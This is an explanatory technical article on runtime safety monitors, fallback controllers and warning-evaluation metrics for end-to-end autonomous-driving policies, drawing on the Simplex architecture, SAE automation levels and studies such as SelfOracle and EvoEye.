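# Runtime safety monitors and fallback responses for end-to-end driving policies

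## What is an end-to-end driving policy, and what can a monitor see of it?

An end-to-end driving policy is a neural network that takes in data from a car's sensors and outputs either steering and speed commands or a short path for the next few seconds. Engineers train it as a whole, mostly on recordings of human driving, instead of writing separate programs to find pedestrians, predict where they will go and decide how to respond. A runtime monitor is a second component that runs alongside the policy and raises an alarm when the policy's behaviour is unsafe or soon will be. The fallback is what the car then does instead of following the policy, such as braking, switching to a simpler driving program or handing control to a person.

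Networks that steer from camera images are older than modern deep learning. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces them to ALVINN, an early system that mapped road images to steering commands. The label "end-to-end" now covers designs with little in common with ALVINN or with each other, and they differ a good deal in what a monitor can read from them.

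### One pedestrian, two designs

Suppose a car is travelling at 40 km/h along a street when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 20 metres ahead.

A modular driving system works in stages. The perception stage turns camera images and laser distance measurements into a list of objects, such as a van and a pedestrian, each with a position, size and speed. The prediction stage estimates that the pedestrian will probably be in the car's lane within about a second. The planning stage draws a path that stops short of that point, and the control stage turns the path into brake pressure. A small program can check what each stage passes to the next, for example by comparing the object list with the raw laser returns or testing whether the planned path runs through a predicted position. If the car fails to brake, engineers can later find out whether the pedestrian was missing from the list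 or the planner made a mistake with a correct list.

Guan and colleagues point out that the handovers can leave a planner working from delayed or simplified summaries that omit information the sensors captured. For example, a pair of feet under the van might be visible in the image but missing from the object list. Avoiding this loss is a large part of the case for training everything together.

In an end-to-end policy, the same images pass through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer produces a latent representation, a set of vectors with no fixed human-readable meaning, and the last layer outputs a path. If the network has detected the pedestrian, the points of the path are closer together and the car slows. If it has not, the path continues past the van at 40 km/h. That path would be right for an empty street, so nobody can tell from the path alone whether the street is empty. Even when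 the car slows, the network may have reacted to the pedestrian, or it may have learned to slow beside parked vans from the drivers in its training data.

### The range of designs

PilotNet (2016), the modern reference point for the simplest design, maps a front-camera image to a steering angle. Later systems added a navigation command as an input, because the right steering at a junction depends on where the car is going. Raw outputs such as steering angles are hard to check without the vehicle's state, because an angle that is harmless at walking pace can be dangerous at speed.

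Most current research systems therefore output a path, and a conventional controller turns it into steering, throttle and brake. Guan and colleagues stress that software can check a path against road edges, collisions and comfort limits before the car follows it. Some of these path planners are strict end-to-end policies, with no component built to represent objects, lanes or predictions. One example is TCP, a camera-based system that predicts a path and controls together. *GGDriver* (2026) is a planner trained without any perception labels.

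Other policies are structured. UniAD chains detection, tracking, mapping, motion forecasting and occupancy prediction (which patches of road something will fill) inside one network, and trains them all to improve the final plan. VAD represents lanes and road users as compact vectors. In both, particular internal vectors represent road users, the car itself or the map. Vision-language policies are another family. Waymo's EMMA writes its plan as text, and SimLingo is trained so that its language and driving actions agree.

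| Design | Example | Output | Readable on the way from sensors to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image to steering | PilotNet | Steering angle | Nothing |
| Strict, sensors to path | TCP | Path and controls | No objects, lanes or predictions |
| Path with side outputs | TransFuser | Path | Detected objects and scene labels, if these outputs still run in the car |
| Structured | UniAD, VAD | Path | Vectors assigned to road users, car and map, and the objects and lanes decoded from them |
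| Vision-language | EMMA, SimLingo | Path or action | Text, where the system generates it |

The last column overstates what a monitor can see of some of these systems. Guan and colleagues distinguish auxiliary supervision, which helps only during training, from an auxiliary interface, which stays visible while the car drives. *AlignDrive* (2026), for instance, trains its network to predict the car's own motion and several extra versions of the path, but drops all of these predictions at run time, so a monitor can't use them.

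Where the side outputs survive, how much they reveal about the plan depends on the architecture. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) argues that they are informative because the object detector and the driving output draw on the same internal features. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the information was probably missing from those features, and the driving output could not have used it either. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) goes further and treats such outputs as indispensable for diagnosing failures. But the inference is less reliable in some architectures, where a correct box around the pedestrian does not prove that the path took the pedestrian into account. PARA-Drive, for example, runs its planner independently of its side tasks. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) builds on PARA-Drive and removes several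 of those tasks because they brought no demonstrable gain in simulated driving in early tests.

### Where a monitor can attach

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) sorts external monitors by whether they read the network's input, its internal representation or its output. For driving policies, it makes sense to add two more sources, the text the policy generates and data from the monitor's own separate sensors.

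A monitor on the sensor input works with any policy because it needs no access to the inside of the network. It can detect a dirty lens, fog or a scene unlike the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three targets for monitoring. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is meant to operate safely, such as certain roads, weather and hours of the day. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the training data. An out-of-model-scope input is one that the network gets wrong, whether or not it resembles the training data.

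A network may handle a strange image well and fail on an ordinary one. A dry street in daylight with a parked van lies inside almost any operational design domain and resembles much of the training data, so an input monitor would not raise an alarm. If the policy then misses a pedestrian, the input was still out of model scope. The operational design domain is also easier to define for a vehicle than for an image. "No heavy rain" is a usable rule for a fleet operator, but Dario and colleagues note that such limits do not always match a boundary in the pixel data.

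The internal activations ought to hold more information, since any reaction the network has to the pedestrian must appear somewhere in them, but they are hard to interpret. Dario and colleagues regard hand-written rules on neuron values as opaque and uninformative for a safety analysis, and researchers usually train a probe instead, a small model that learns from recorded failures which patterns tend to come before them. Structured policies make interpretation easier. The probe in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reads the vectors for road users, the car and the map separately, so its scores hint at where the problem is, though they don't prove a cause. A strict policy doesn't divide its activations this way. It is also unclear how much the internals add. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing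 Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, found that a monitor given only VAD's planned path, the navigation command and the car's own motion predicted large departures from the human driver's path better than a probe of VAD's internal planning vectors did.

Generated text is the easiest signal for a monitor to read, but it may be the hardest to trust. Guan and colleagues warn that explanations may not match the action and that language represents distances in metres poorly. *DRIFT* (2026) shows that the text and the driving can be only loosely connected. It trains a small module to imitate a language model's internal reasoning vectors, and the planner can run on these imitations with the language model switched off and no loss in driving performance. A monitor that depended on the text would have no input while the language model was off.

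A monitor can always see the policy's output, and if that output is a path, it is given in metres and seconds. The monitor can reject a path that no car could follow, or one that swings from side to side between updates. But the output doesn't describe the scene, so these checks would miss the error in the path past the van, which is smooth and steady but wrong.

To find that fault, a monitor needs a picture of the street from another source. A monitor that compares the path with its own picture is an independent checker. Ferreira and colleagues note that a factory robot can simply compare its braking distance with the nearest laser return, but a car has to treat pedestrians and moving vehicles differently. A laser signal alone doesn't distinguish them, and a car that stopped for every return would hardly be usable. So the checker needs a perception system too, quite possibly another neural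 network, which can have its own blind spots. If it shares cameras with the policy, one blinded camera can make both fail, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

### The Simplex arrangement

Much of the work on guarding learned drivers combines a complex driver that nobody can fully verify, a simpler monitor, and a trusted fallback that takes over when the monitor raises an alarm. This arrangement comes from the Simplex architecture, which originally had nothing to do with neural networks. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) wanted to let factories and radar operators install new software without a shutdown. The standard protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and take a majority vote. But the copies share every design error, and voting creates an "upgrade paradox". A new version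 never wins a vote if only a minority of the computers run it, but if the majority run it, a bug in it makes the system fail.

Their solution was to stop comparing outputs. Two controllers may act differently as long as both meet the requirements, just as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep an airline passenger alive. The monitor checks whether the machine is in an operational, hazardous or mishap state, where a mishap means actual damage or injury. It deliberately ignores the controllers' internal states, so that programs that work differently inside can meet the same standard. This is appealing for neural networks, because their internal states are hard to interpret.

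Sha later explained the principle in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, using a sorting program as an example. A fast but unverified program is allowed to reorder the items in a list, but not to add, delete or alter them. A small verified routine then checks that the list is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program exceeds its time limit, a slow verified program sorts the list instead. The result is therefore always correct, and usually produced quickly. Control commands can't be checked this directly, because often nobody can determine whether a given command is correct. Sha instead judges a command by its possible result, rejecting it if it might lead to instability and accepting it otherwise. His real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should stay within the limits that a simpler controller, based on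 the older 747's control laws, can handle.

*Certified Control* (2021) applies the idea to self-driving cars. The designer defines the safe states and, inside them, a smaller recovery region from which the fallback can always keep the system safe. The switch to the fallback has to happen while the car is still in that region. If the fallback in the pedestrian example brakes at 7 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds, the stopping distance from speed *v* is *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *t* is the delay and *a* is the deceleration. At 40 km/h (11.1 m/s), that is 3.3 + 8.8, or about 12 metres. The pedestrian is 20 metres away, so the monitor has roughly 0.7 seconds to raise the alarm. After that, the car may still look safe because it is several metres from the pedestrian, but braking can no longer prevent a collision if the pedestrian stays in the lane.

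The guarantee holds only if the fallback works, runs on time and cannot be affected by faults in the complex driver. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a failure in which a fault in the operating system crashes the fallback or the switch and so removes the protection. The original scheme also expects engineers to verify the fallback in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace that verification, so even the fallback may be a neural network.

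Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi assume that the machine's state is observable, which is their most troublesome assumption for a car in traffic. It held in their demonstration because a sensor can measure the angle of an inverted pendulum. No sensor directly measures whether a pedestrian is behind a van, so a perception system has to infer it. Ferreira and colleagues observe that traditional monitors often take this inference for granted. If perception misses the pedestrian, even a monitor with a flawless rule will approve the path. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) belongs to a line of work that responds by applying Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi's arrangement to perception, using different algorithms or sensors in the hope that they share fewer faults.

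### Who has to supply the fallback

The fallback in a factory is a program, but in a car it may be a person, depending on the level of automation. J3016, a document from the engineering body SAE International, defines these levels, which run from 0 to 5. A level applies to the feature in use, not the type of network, so the same end-to-end policy could run at Level 2 in one car and Level 4 in another.

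Up to Level 2, the human driver is the fallback. A Level 2 feature steers and controls speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly and step in without waiting for a prompt. From Level 3, the system performs the whole driving task inside its operational design domain. A Level 3 system can still ask a "fallback-ready user" to take over. This user need not watch the road but must respond to the request. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a traffic-jam feature that alerts the driver when the traffic clears or a snowstorm begins. According to SAE International (2016), an edition SAE has since replaced, the system can keep driving for at least several seconds after such a request.

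At Levels 4 and 5, the system must perform the fallback itself and reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state such as being parked on the hard shoulder. Level 4 systems operate only within a limited domain, while Level 5 systems have no such limit. Levels 3 and 4 overlap slightly. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade publication, reports that the 2021 revision allows some automated fallback at Level 3 and some alerts to occupants at Level 4.

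None of these handovers would help the pedestrian, because at 40 km/h the car covers the 20 metres in 1.8 seconds, and a person who has been reading needs longer than that to take over. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) makes crash avoidance part of the automated system's job at Levels 3 to 5, and permits crash-avoidance features at every level. A human fallback therefore suits hazards that build slowly, such as worsening weather. For sudden hazards, the car needs an automatic response even at Level 2, where the driver is supposed to be watching but may not react in time.

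## How early and how accurate must a warning be?

Automatic braking can still begin too late. An alarm's lead time is the time between the alarm and the harm it warns of. Simple arithmetic gives the lead time a car needs for an emergency stop.

### The time that braking takes

At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres a second. Braking at 8 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road, it needs about 12 metres to come to rest. If the alarm sounds 0.7 seconds before the car would hit a stationary obstacle, the obstacle is 9.7 metres away, so even instant braking can't prevent the collision. The car hits at about 22 km/h. This impact speed is the square root of *v*² − 2*ad*, where *v* is the speed before braking, *a* the deceleration and *d* the distance left. If the system takes 0.3 seconds to switch controllers and build up brake pressure, the car travels 4.2 metres at 50 km/h before braking starts, and hits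 at about 37 km/h.

The late alarm is still useful because impact energy grows with the square of the speed. At 22 km/h the car has about a fifth of the energy it had at 50 km/h, and at 37 km/h it has a little over half.

Avoiding the collision altogether requires a lead time of at least *t* + *v*/2*a*, where *t* is the delay. That is about 1.2 seconds in this example, rising to 2 seconds at 100 km/h, or at 50 km/h on a road slippery enough to halve the braking. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) train a monitor to predict collisions up to 3 seconds ahead, the upper end of the range that earlier studies considered useful for preventive action. They test it in simulation on Apollo, Baidu's modular driving system, in a highway scenario where other cars cut in and at a junction without protected turns.

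### What a 5% error rate amounts to

A monitor usually gives a risk score to each frame (each moment at which it makes a judgement) and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Recall is the share of real hazards that raise an alarm. Precision is the share of alarms that concern a real hazard. The false-positive rate is the share of safe frames that the monitor flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both recall and the false-positive rate.

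Researchers often compare monitors at a false-positive rate of 5%, but at that rate most flagged frames are false alarms if hazards are rare. A monitor that checks ten frames a second checks 36,000 an hour, and if nearly all of them are safe, it wrongly flags about 1,800. Suppose the hour also contains one real hazard that lasts two seconds, or 20 frames, and the monitor flags 16 of those. Precision is then 16 out of roughly 1,815, just under 1%. If such a hazard occurs only once in 100 hours, precision falls to about one in 11,000, even though the monitor's recall and false-positive rate are the same.

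Researchers fill test sets with hazards, which makes a monitor's precision look better than it would be on an ordinary road. In Cheng and colleagues' junction test, three quarters of the runs end in a collision and 15% of the frames are hazardous. Their monitor had 71% precision and 65% recall in that test. In the highway test, only 4% of frames are hazardous. With hazards that rare, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 35%, and on an ordinary road it would be far lower.

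Two common summary scores, ROC-AUC and PR-AUC, don't require choosing a threshold. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen hazardous frame gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1. *Resolving power* (2023) describes PR-AUC as roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the share of hazardous frames, so the figure means little unless that share is known. On the highway, Cheng and colleagues' monitor had a ROC-AUC of 0.77 and a PR-AUC of 0.22, where guessing would give a PR-AUC of about 0.04.

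Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots can be misleading when hazards are rare, because readers misjudge what a low false-positive rate implies. Precision is therefore worth checking, but PR-AUC isn't a better score in general. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show that PR-AUC can unduly favour improvements in groups where positives are already common. Better warnings at busy junctions might therefore raise a driving monitor's score more than better warnings on quiet roads. PR-AUC also changes with the definition of a hazardous frame. When Liang and colleagues extended their warning window from one second to three, the PR-AUC of one unchanged probe rose from 0.18 to 0.32, while its ROC-AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.80.

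### Frames and events

A single timely alarm may be enough to prevent a crash, even if the monitor misses many of the frames leading up to it. Event recall counts a hazard as caught if the monitor raised an alarm on at least one frame, so it is often much higher than frame recall. On the highway, Cheng and colleagues' monitor flagged 49% of the hazardous frames but raised an alarm before all 25 collisions.

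Stray alarms can inflate event recall. Cheng and colleagues also tested Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for keeping a safe distance. It appeared to detect three of the 25 highway collisions, but its frame recall was zero because every frame it flagged fell outside the three seconds before impact. Liang and colleagues prevent this by counting only alarms inside a fixed window before the event. They also assign missed events a lead time of zero, so that a monitor can't raise its average lead time by missing difficult cases.

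Published lead times need the same caution. The median highway warning in *EvoEye* came 4.2 seconds before the collision, but Cheng and colleagues label frames as hazardous only in the last three seconds. In at least half of the collision runs, then, the first alarm sounded on a frame that their own labels class as safe. Some of these alarms may reflect an early sign of danger. Others are probably luck, since the monitor also raised alarms in 42 of the 50 highway runs that ended without a collision. (This count, like those in the table below, follows from the precision and recall they report.)

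A warning can also count as a success even if it comes too late. At the junction, a simple rule based on time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) warned before every crash, but with a median lead of only 1.1 seconds. Given that much warning, the car in the braking example, with its 0.3-second delay, would still hit the obstacle at about 14 km/h. Safety therefore depends on coverage, the share of hazards that the monitor detects early enough for the fallback to prevent or lessen the harm.

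*BATON* (2026) comes closer to measuring this by setting a limit on false alarms per hour and a minimum lead time. It uses recordings of real driving, though its models predict handovers between the driver and the automation instead of crashes. With one false alarm allowed per hour, a decision-tree model caught 28% of the events in one task. This fell to 24% when the warning had to come at least two seconds before the event, and to 12% at three seconds. The same type of model caught 4% of events in another task and none in a third.

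### Waiting for more than one alarm

One way to reduce false alarms is to act only when several alarms occur within a short window. If each frame had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, any given three frames in a row would all be wrong about once in 8,000 times, or four to five times an hour at ten frames a second. Waiting for two more frames delays the response by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres. *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a buffer of this kind, which triggers a takeover once enough recent frames contain an alarm.

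In practice, false alarms are not independent, because consecutive frames look almost the same and whatever misled the monitor in one frame is usually still there in the next. Cheng and colleagues compared a single alarm with three consecutive ones at 20 frames a second, so waiting for the third alarm added only 0.1 seconds.

| Test and target false-positive rate | One alarm: collisions caught | One alarm: safe runs flagged | Three in a row: collisions caught | Three in a row: safe runs flagged |
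|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 5% | 25 of 25 | 42 of 50 | 25 of 25 | 39 of 50 |
| Highway, 1% | 21 of 25 | 30 of 50 | 16 of 25 | 19 of 50 |
| Junction, 5% | 98 of 99 | 26 of 33 | 91 of 99 | 18 of 33 |
| Junction, 1% | 64 of 99 | 4 of 33 | 55 of 99 | 2 of 33 |

On the highway at the 5% target, waiting removed the false alarms from only three of 42 runs. At the 1% target, it removed them from 11, but the monitor then missed five collisions that a single alarm would have caught. The highway runs average about 22 seconds, so a car that braked in 19 of 50 safe runs would be unusable. But these runs are deliberately difficult, and ordinary traffic should set off fewer alarms per minute.

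### Choosing the threshold

Researchers can hit a 5% false-positive rate almost exactly if they set the threshold after seeing the test data, but this makes the monitor look better than it would in use, where engineers must set the threshold before the car meets new roads. Liang and colleagues chose the threshold for their main results on the same routes they were scoring. When they also tested thresholds fixed in advance, the false-positive rate on new routes ranged from 2.7% to 6.4%. Cheng and colleagues set their thresholds using separate validation runs, and their highway results imply an actual rate of about 7% for the 5% target and nearly 2% for the 1% target.

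The error can be much larger when the task changes. In *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), one monitor for simulated robot arms was tuned to raise false alarms in 5% of successful attempts, but raised them in 26.5% on held-out tasks. Small calibration sets are another problem. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), also about robots, reports no false-alarm rate for its real-world runs because, with only five calibration runs, the observed rate could move only in steps of 20 percentage points, which was too coarse to set a 10% threshold.

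The most systematic evidence on this question comes from image classifiers. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, built 24 monitors from three image datasets, two network designs and four scoring methods. They exposed each monitor to nine threats, including unfamiliar objects, blurring and deliberate attacks on the network. For each threat they tuned the threshold on four different sets of images:

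- normal images only
- normal images and examples of the threat that the test would contain
- normal images and examples of the other eight threats
- normal images and examples of all nine threats

Knowing the threat in advance worked best, and Dang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect comparable performance without it. This is a problem for a safety monitor, whose main purpose is to catch what its designers did not foresee. The finding also means that results are optimistic when the validation and test data contain the same kinds of failure, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

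Adding a broad mix of other threats did not solve the problem. Including the right threat in the mix did not improve the result, because the other eight diluted its influence. In one example, the mixed threats spread out the scores of both correct and incorrect predictions, so no threshold separated the two well. When the designers don't know the threat, Dang and colleagues recommend tuning on normal images alone.

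The metric used to set the threshold also mattered. Dang and colleagues first optimised F1, which combines precision and recall, but in 116 of 864 experiments this set the threshold so low that the monitor rejected every image. Balancing the data before computing F1 gave cautious monitors with high recall. Optimising the g-mean instead, which is the square root of the product of recall and one minus the false-positive rate, gave fewer false alarms. The usual rule of thumb, accepting 95% of correct predictions, did worse than the g-mean on measures that balance missed errors against false alarms. It is not known whether the same ranking holds for driving monitors, since a classifier judges separate images and a car has to act on a sequence.

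### Judging a crash that did not happen

When the monitor raises an alarm and the car brakes without crashing, the alarm may have prevented a crash, or there may have been no danger. The recording of the drive is the same in both cases, because a successful intervention prevents the crash that would have shown it was needed.

Wang and colleagues count a takeover as necessary if it occurs in the three seconds before a recorded violation, such as a collision. If the fallback is active during the run, this rule would count a takeover that prevented a collision as a false alarm, and one that failed to prevent it as correct. Using violations from a run without the fallback avoids this problem, but the two runs may already have diverged by the time of the alarm.

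The better method is to compare what happens with and without the intervention, starting from the same situation. Ferreira and colleagues describe simulator tests that do this for whole scenarios. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) defines three quantities for the comparison. Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard is what remains compared with a system that makes no errors, and availability cost is the useful performance the monitor takes away. Dario and colleagues applied these measures to an aircraft-landing vision system that made errors on about 20% of images. Three kinds of monitor together rejected about half of the errors, with an availability cost of about 0.3.

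Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues make the comparison at many moments within a run. They save the state of the simulated robot and its policy, then restart from it repeatedly, either letting the policy continue or triggering a scripted recovery. Of 66 failed attempts by one policy, only 14 contained any moment from which continuing would probably have succeeded. With the scripted recovery as a second option, the number rose to 34. Whether an alarm is early enough therefore depends on the fallback as well as the monitor.

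They also calculate how many false alarms are affordable. In simplified form, the break-even false-alarm rate is

*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *dB*/*C*

where *p* is the share of attempts that fail, *d* is the share of failures that the monitor catches, *B* is the average saving from each catch and *C* is the cost of a false alarm. When the response was to stop and start again, even an ideal detector could afford false alarms in only 2.0 to 3.3% of successful attempts. One real monitor caught 88% of the failures, but so late that its break-even rate was 1%, and its actual rate was 7%. Doing nothing would have been cheaper. A high ROC-AUC was no guarantee of value either. Every failure in the experiment was a timeout, so a score that merely counted elapsed steps reached a perfect 1.0.

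In driving, *B* is far larger relative to *C*, because braking can save a life, while stopping a failed robot early only saves time. But *p* is far smaller. Say one trip in 10,000 would end in a crash that the monitor could prevent, and preventing it were worth 1,000 unnecessary emergency stops. Even a monitor that caught every such crash would then do more harm than good if it stopped unnecessarily on more than about one trip in ten. An unnecessary stop can also cause a rear-end collision, which would raise *C* and lower that limit.

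## Can the sensor input alone show that the policy is out of its depth?

Engineers can build an input monitor without recordings of crashes, which are rare. They assume that a network drives well in conditions like those in its training data and badly elsewhere, so they treat an unfamiliar image as a warning.

### How an autoencoder monitor works

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. One half compresses an image into a much shorter list of numbers, and the other half rebuilds the image from that list. The list is too short to hold every detail, so the network relies on patterns in its training images. After training on sunny roads, it can reproduce tarmac, lane edges and blue sky fairly accurately, but it usually reproduces a road in heavy snow less accurately.

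Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used this effect in SelfOracle, an early monitor for end-to-end driving. They first record normal driving and train the autoencoder on the frames. They then measure each frame's reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the image *x* and its copy *x*′:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = (1/*WHC*) Σ (*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ)²

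Here *W* and *H* are the width and height in pixels, *C* is the number of colour channels, and the sum runs over all *WHC* colour values in the image.

The next step is to decide how large an error must be to count as abnormal. If the error at each pixel roughly follows a bell curve, the average of the squared errors roughly follows a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with no negative values. Stocco and Calzana fit this curve to the errors from normal driving and choose an acceptable false-alarm rate ε. The threshold is the error that only a share ε of normal frames should exceed, or θ = *F*⁻¹(1 − ε), where *F* is the fitted curve's cumulative distribution. In their worked example, the curve has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, which gives an average error of 0.038 and a threshold of about 0.056 for a 5% false-alarm rate or about 0.065 for 1%. While the car drives, the monitor averages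 the last few errors before comparing them with the threshold, so that one odd frame doesn't set off an alarm.

Averaging over the whole image makes the error insensitive to small objects. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a pedestrian who fills 1% of the image can add at most 0.01 to the error, even if the autoencoder gets all those pixels completely wrong. In the worked example, even the lower threshold is 0.018 above the average error, so the pedestrian would not push a frame with average error up to it. Snow and darkness change nearly every pixel, so they are much easier to detect.

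### SelfOracle's results

Stocco and Calzana tested the monitor on Epoch, Chauffeur and NVIDIA's DAVE-2, three networks that steer from camera images. They trained each one until it could drive several laps of three simulated tracks in normal conditions without crashing or leaving the road. They then added a day-night cycle, rain, snow and fog to the simulator, and combined the day-night cycle with each type of weather. Each effect grew and faded over 60 seconds. They ran each network on each track in all eight conditions, including the normal one, for a total of 72 simulations of two laps each, at up to 30 mph.

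The SelfOracle paper scored its monitors on windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds. An alarm counted as a success only if it fell in a window that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. SelfOracle is a family of monitors that use different kinds of autoencoder. The table gives results for the simplest one, with a single hidden layer, and for a variational autoencoder, which learns a probability distribution over its compressed codes. It also includes DeepRoad (2018), an earlier tool that compares an image's visual features with those of training images.

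| Monitor | Target false-alarm rate | Failures caught | Safe windows flagged, altered conditions | Safe windows flagged, normal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 5% | 77% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Variational autoencoder | 1% | 56% | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Simple autoencoder | 5% | 72% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| Simple autoencoder | 1% | 60% | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| DeepRoad | 5% | 33% | 9.7% | 5.4% |
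| DeepRoad | 1% | 21% | 6.3% | 4.0% |

The paper's introduction reports the 77% detection rate with a 1% false-alarm rate, but the detailed results show a false-alarm rate of 4.6% in normal driving, or about 55 false alarms an hour with three-second windows. The stricter threshold reduces this to two or three an hour, but the monitor then misses nearly half of the failures.

The autoencoders caught more than twice as many failures as DeepRoad, with similar numbers of false alarms. However, Stocco and Calzana had to rebuild DeepRoad from its published description because its code was not available, and it needed so much memory that they could train it on only 3,000 images. Another design, which predicts the next frame from the previous ones, had the highest PR-AUC but caught only 10% of failures at the 5% setting. It ranked the windows well, but its fitted threshold was far too high.

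Stocco and Calzana claim that SelfOracle can predict failures "up to 6 seconds in advance" because its PR-AUC fell only slightly as they lengthened the required warning time. They don't report the share of failures caught at each lead time. They also caution that the test design may explain the result, since the tracks contained an injected anomaly, such as snow, almost continuously. An alarm six seconds before a crash may have been a response to the snow, and might have sounded even if no crash had followed.

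A bigger reason to be careful with the 77% is that the test favored input monitors. The networks had already mastered the tracks in normal conditions, so nearly every failure must have come from unfamiliar light or weather, which input monitors are best at detecting. On a real road, a policy also fails in ordinary conditions, and the test included few of those failures.

In *DeepGuard*, Hussain, Ali and Hong (2021) applied the same method to the same three networks in a version of the same simulator. Their best variants predicted 93% of failures on Chauffeur, 83% on DAVE-2 and 80% on Epoch. They also connected the monitor to a fallback that could slow the car, brake hard or switch off the automated driving, and reported that the fallback prevented 89% of the predicted failures. This suggests that the warnings can come early enough to be useful, at least at low speed and when conditions worsen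 gradually. It provides little evidence on whether the method works for other policies or other kinds of failure.

### Why unfamiliar and unsafe are different

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers who build monitors to find unfamiliar inputs are solving the wrong problem. They define a network's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

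*D* = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)}

where *f*(*x*) is the network's answer and Ω(*x*) is the right one. A perfect safety monitor would reject exactly the inputs outside this set. A perfect out-of-distribution detector works from a different set, the training distribution, whose limits are poorly defined. Guérin and colleagues illustrate the difficulty by brightening photographs step by step. An image classifier's accuracy falls from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. There is no obvious step at which the photographs stop belonging to the training distribution.

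Their main experiment measured how many of a network's mistakes a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch. They paired three image datasets with nine kinds of unfamiliar data each. Some contained new types of object, some were brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the test images, and some were deliberate attacks on the network. For each pairing, they simulated a detector that rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every normal one. With new types of object, this detector missed more than 7% of the mistakes in at least half of the experiments. It did worse on the altered and attacked images, where it also rejected many images that the network had got right.

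Suppose a test contains 1,000 normal images and 1,000 from the third brightness level, where the network's accuracy is 55%. The ideal detector rejects all the brightened images, which removes 448 mistakes but also 552 correct answers. It accepts all the normal images, including 63 that the network gets wrong.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, and the one that caught the largest share of the network's mistakes was not the best at catching unfamiliar images. A team that chose its monitor on a standard out-of-distribution benchmark could therefore pick one that catches fewer of the network's mistakes.

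These experiments use image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs will always be wrong about a frog, so rejecting new types of object never discards a correct answer. A driving policy is not limited to such a list and may well brake correctly for an animal that was not in its training data, so flagging even a completely new object may be a false alarm.

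SelfOracle's results show that a policy can handle strange input. At the 5% setting, the variational autoencoder raised 405 correct alarms in altered conditions and 1,027 false ones. In each false alarm, the image was unusual enough to cross the threshold, but no crash or road departure followed in the period the test covered. The car may have steered imprecisely, since Stocco and Calzana show one drifting from the middle of the road in light rain. But a car that stopped at every alarm would have stopped mostly when the policy could have continued.

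Advani and colleagues found the opposite case when they tested VAD. They counted a frame as a failure if VAD's planned path was on average more than two metres from the human driver's path, or if it would have hit a road user that the human avoided. VAD failed on 31% of frames. They then scored how unusual each front-camera image was, but the score predicted failures no better than guessing, with a ROC-AUC of 0.500. A similar score for VAD's bird's-eye-view features reached only 0.526. Many of the errors came in ordinary bends and turns. After three seconds, VAD's path was more than a metre too far to one side in 25% of cases on nearly straight paths and 53% on strongly curved ones.

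The test by Advani and colleagues differs from the SelfOracle experiment. It used recorded drives, so VAD's mistakes never led to a crash, and a path that differs from the human's may still be safe. It also measured novelty in features that VAD had extracted from the images, without an autoencoder. The two findings are still consistent. Novelty predicts failure when it causes the failure, as it did in the simulated snow. The VAD test used scenes from the same dataset as the training scenes, where most mistakes have other causes.

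Novelty was more useful in a second task that Advani and colleagues studied, in which a network called LaneSegNet maps the lanes around the car. A novelty score based on the bird's-eye-view features predicted large errors with a ROC-AUC of 0.73. A small network trained on examples of LaneSegNet's errors reached 0.77 with the same features.

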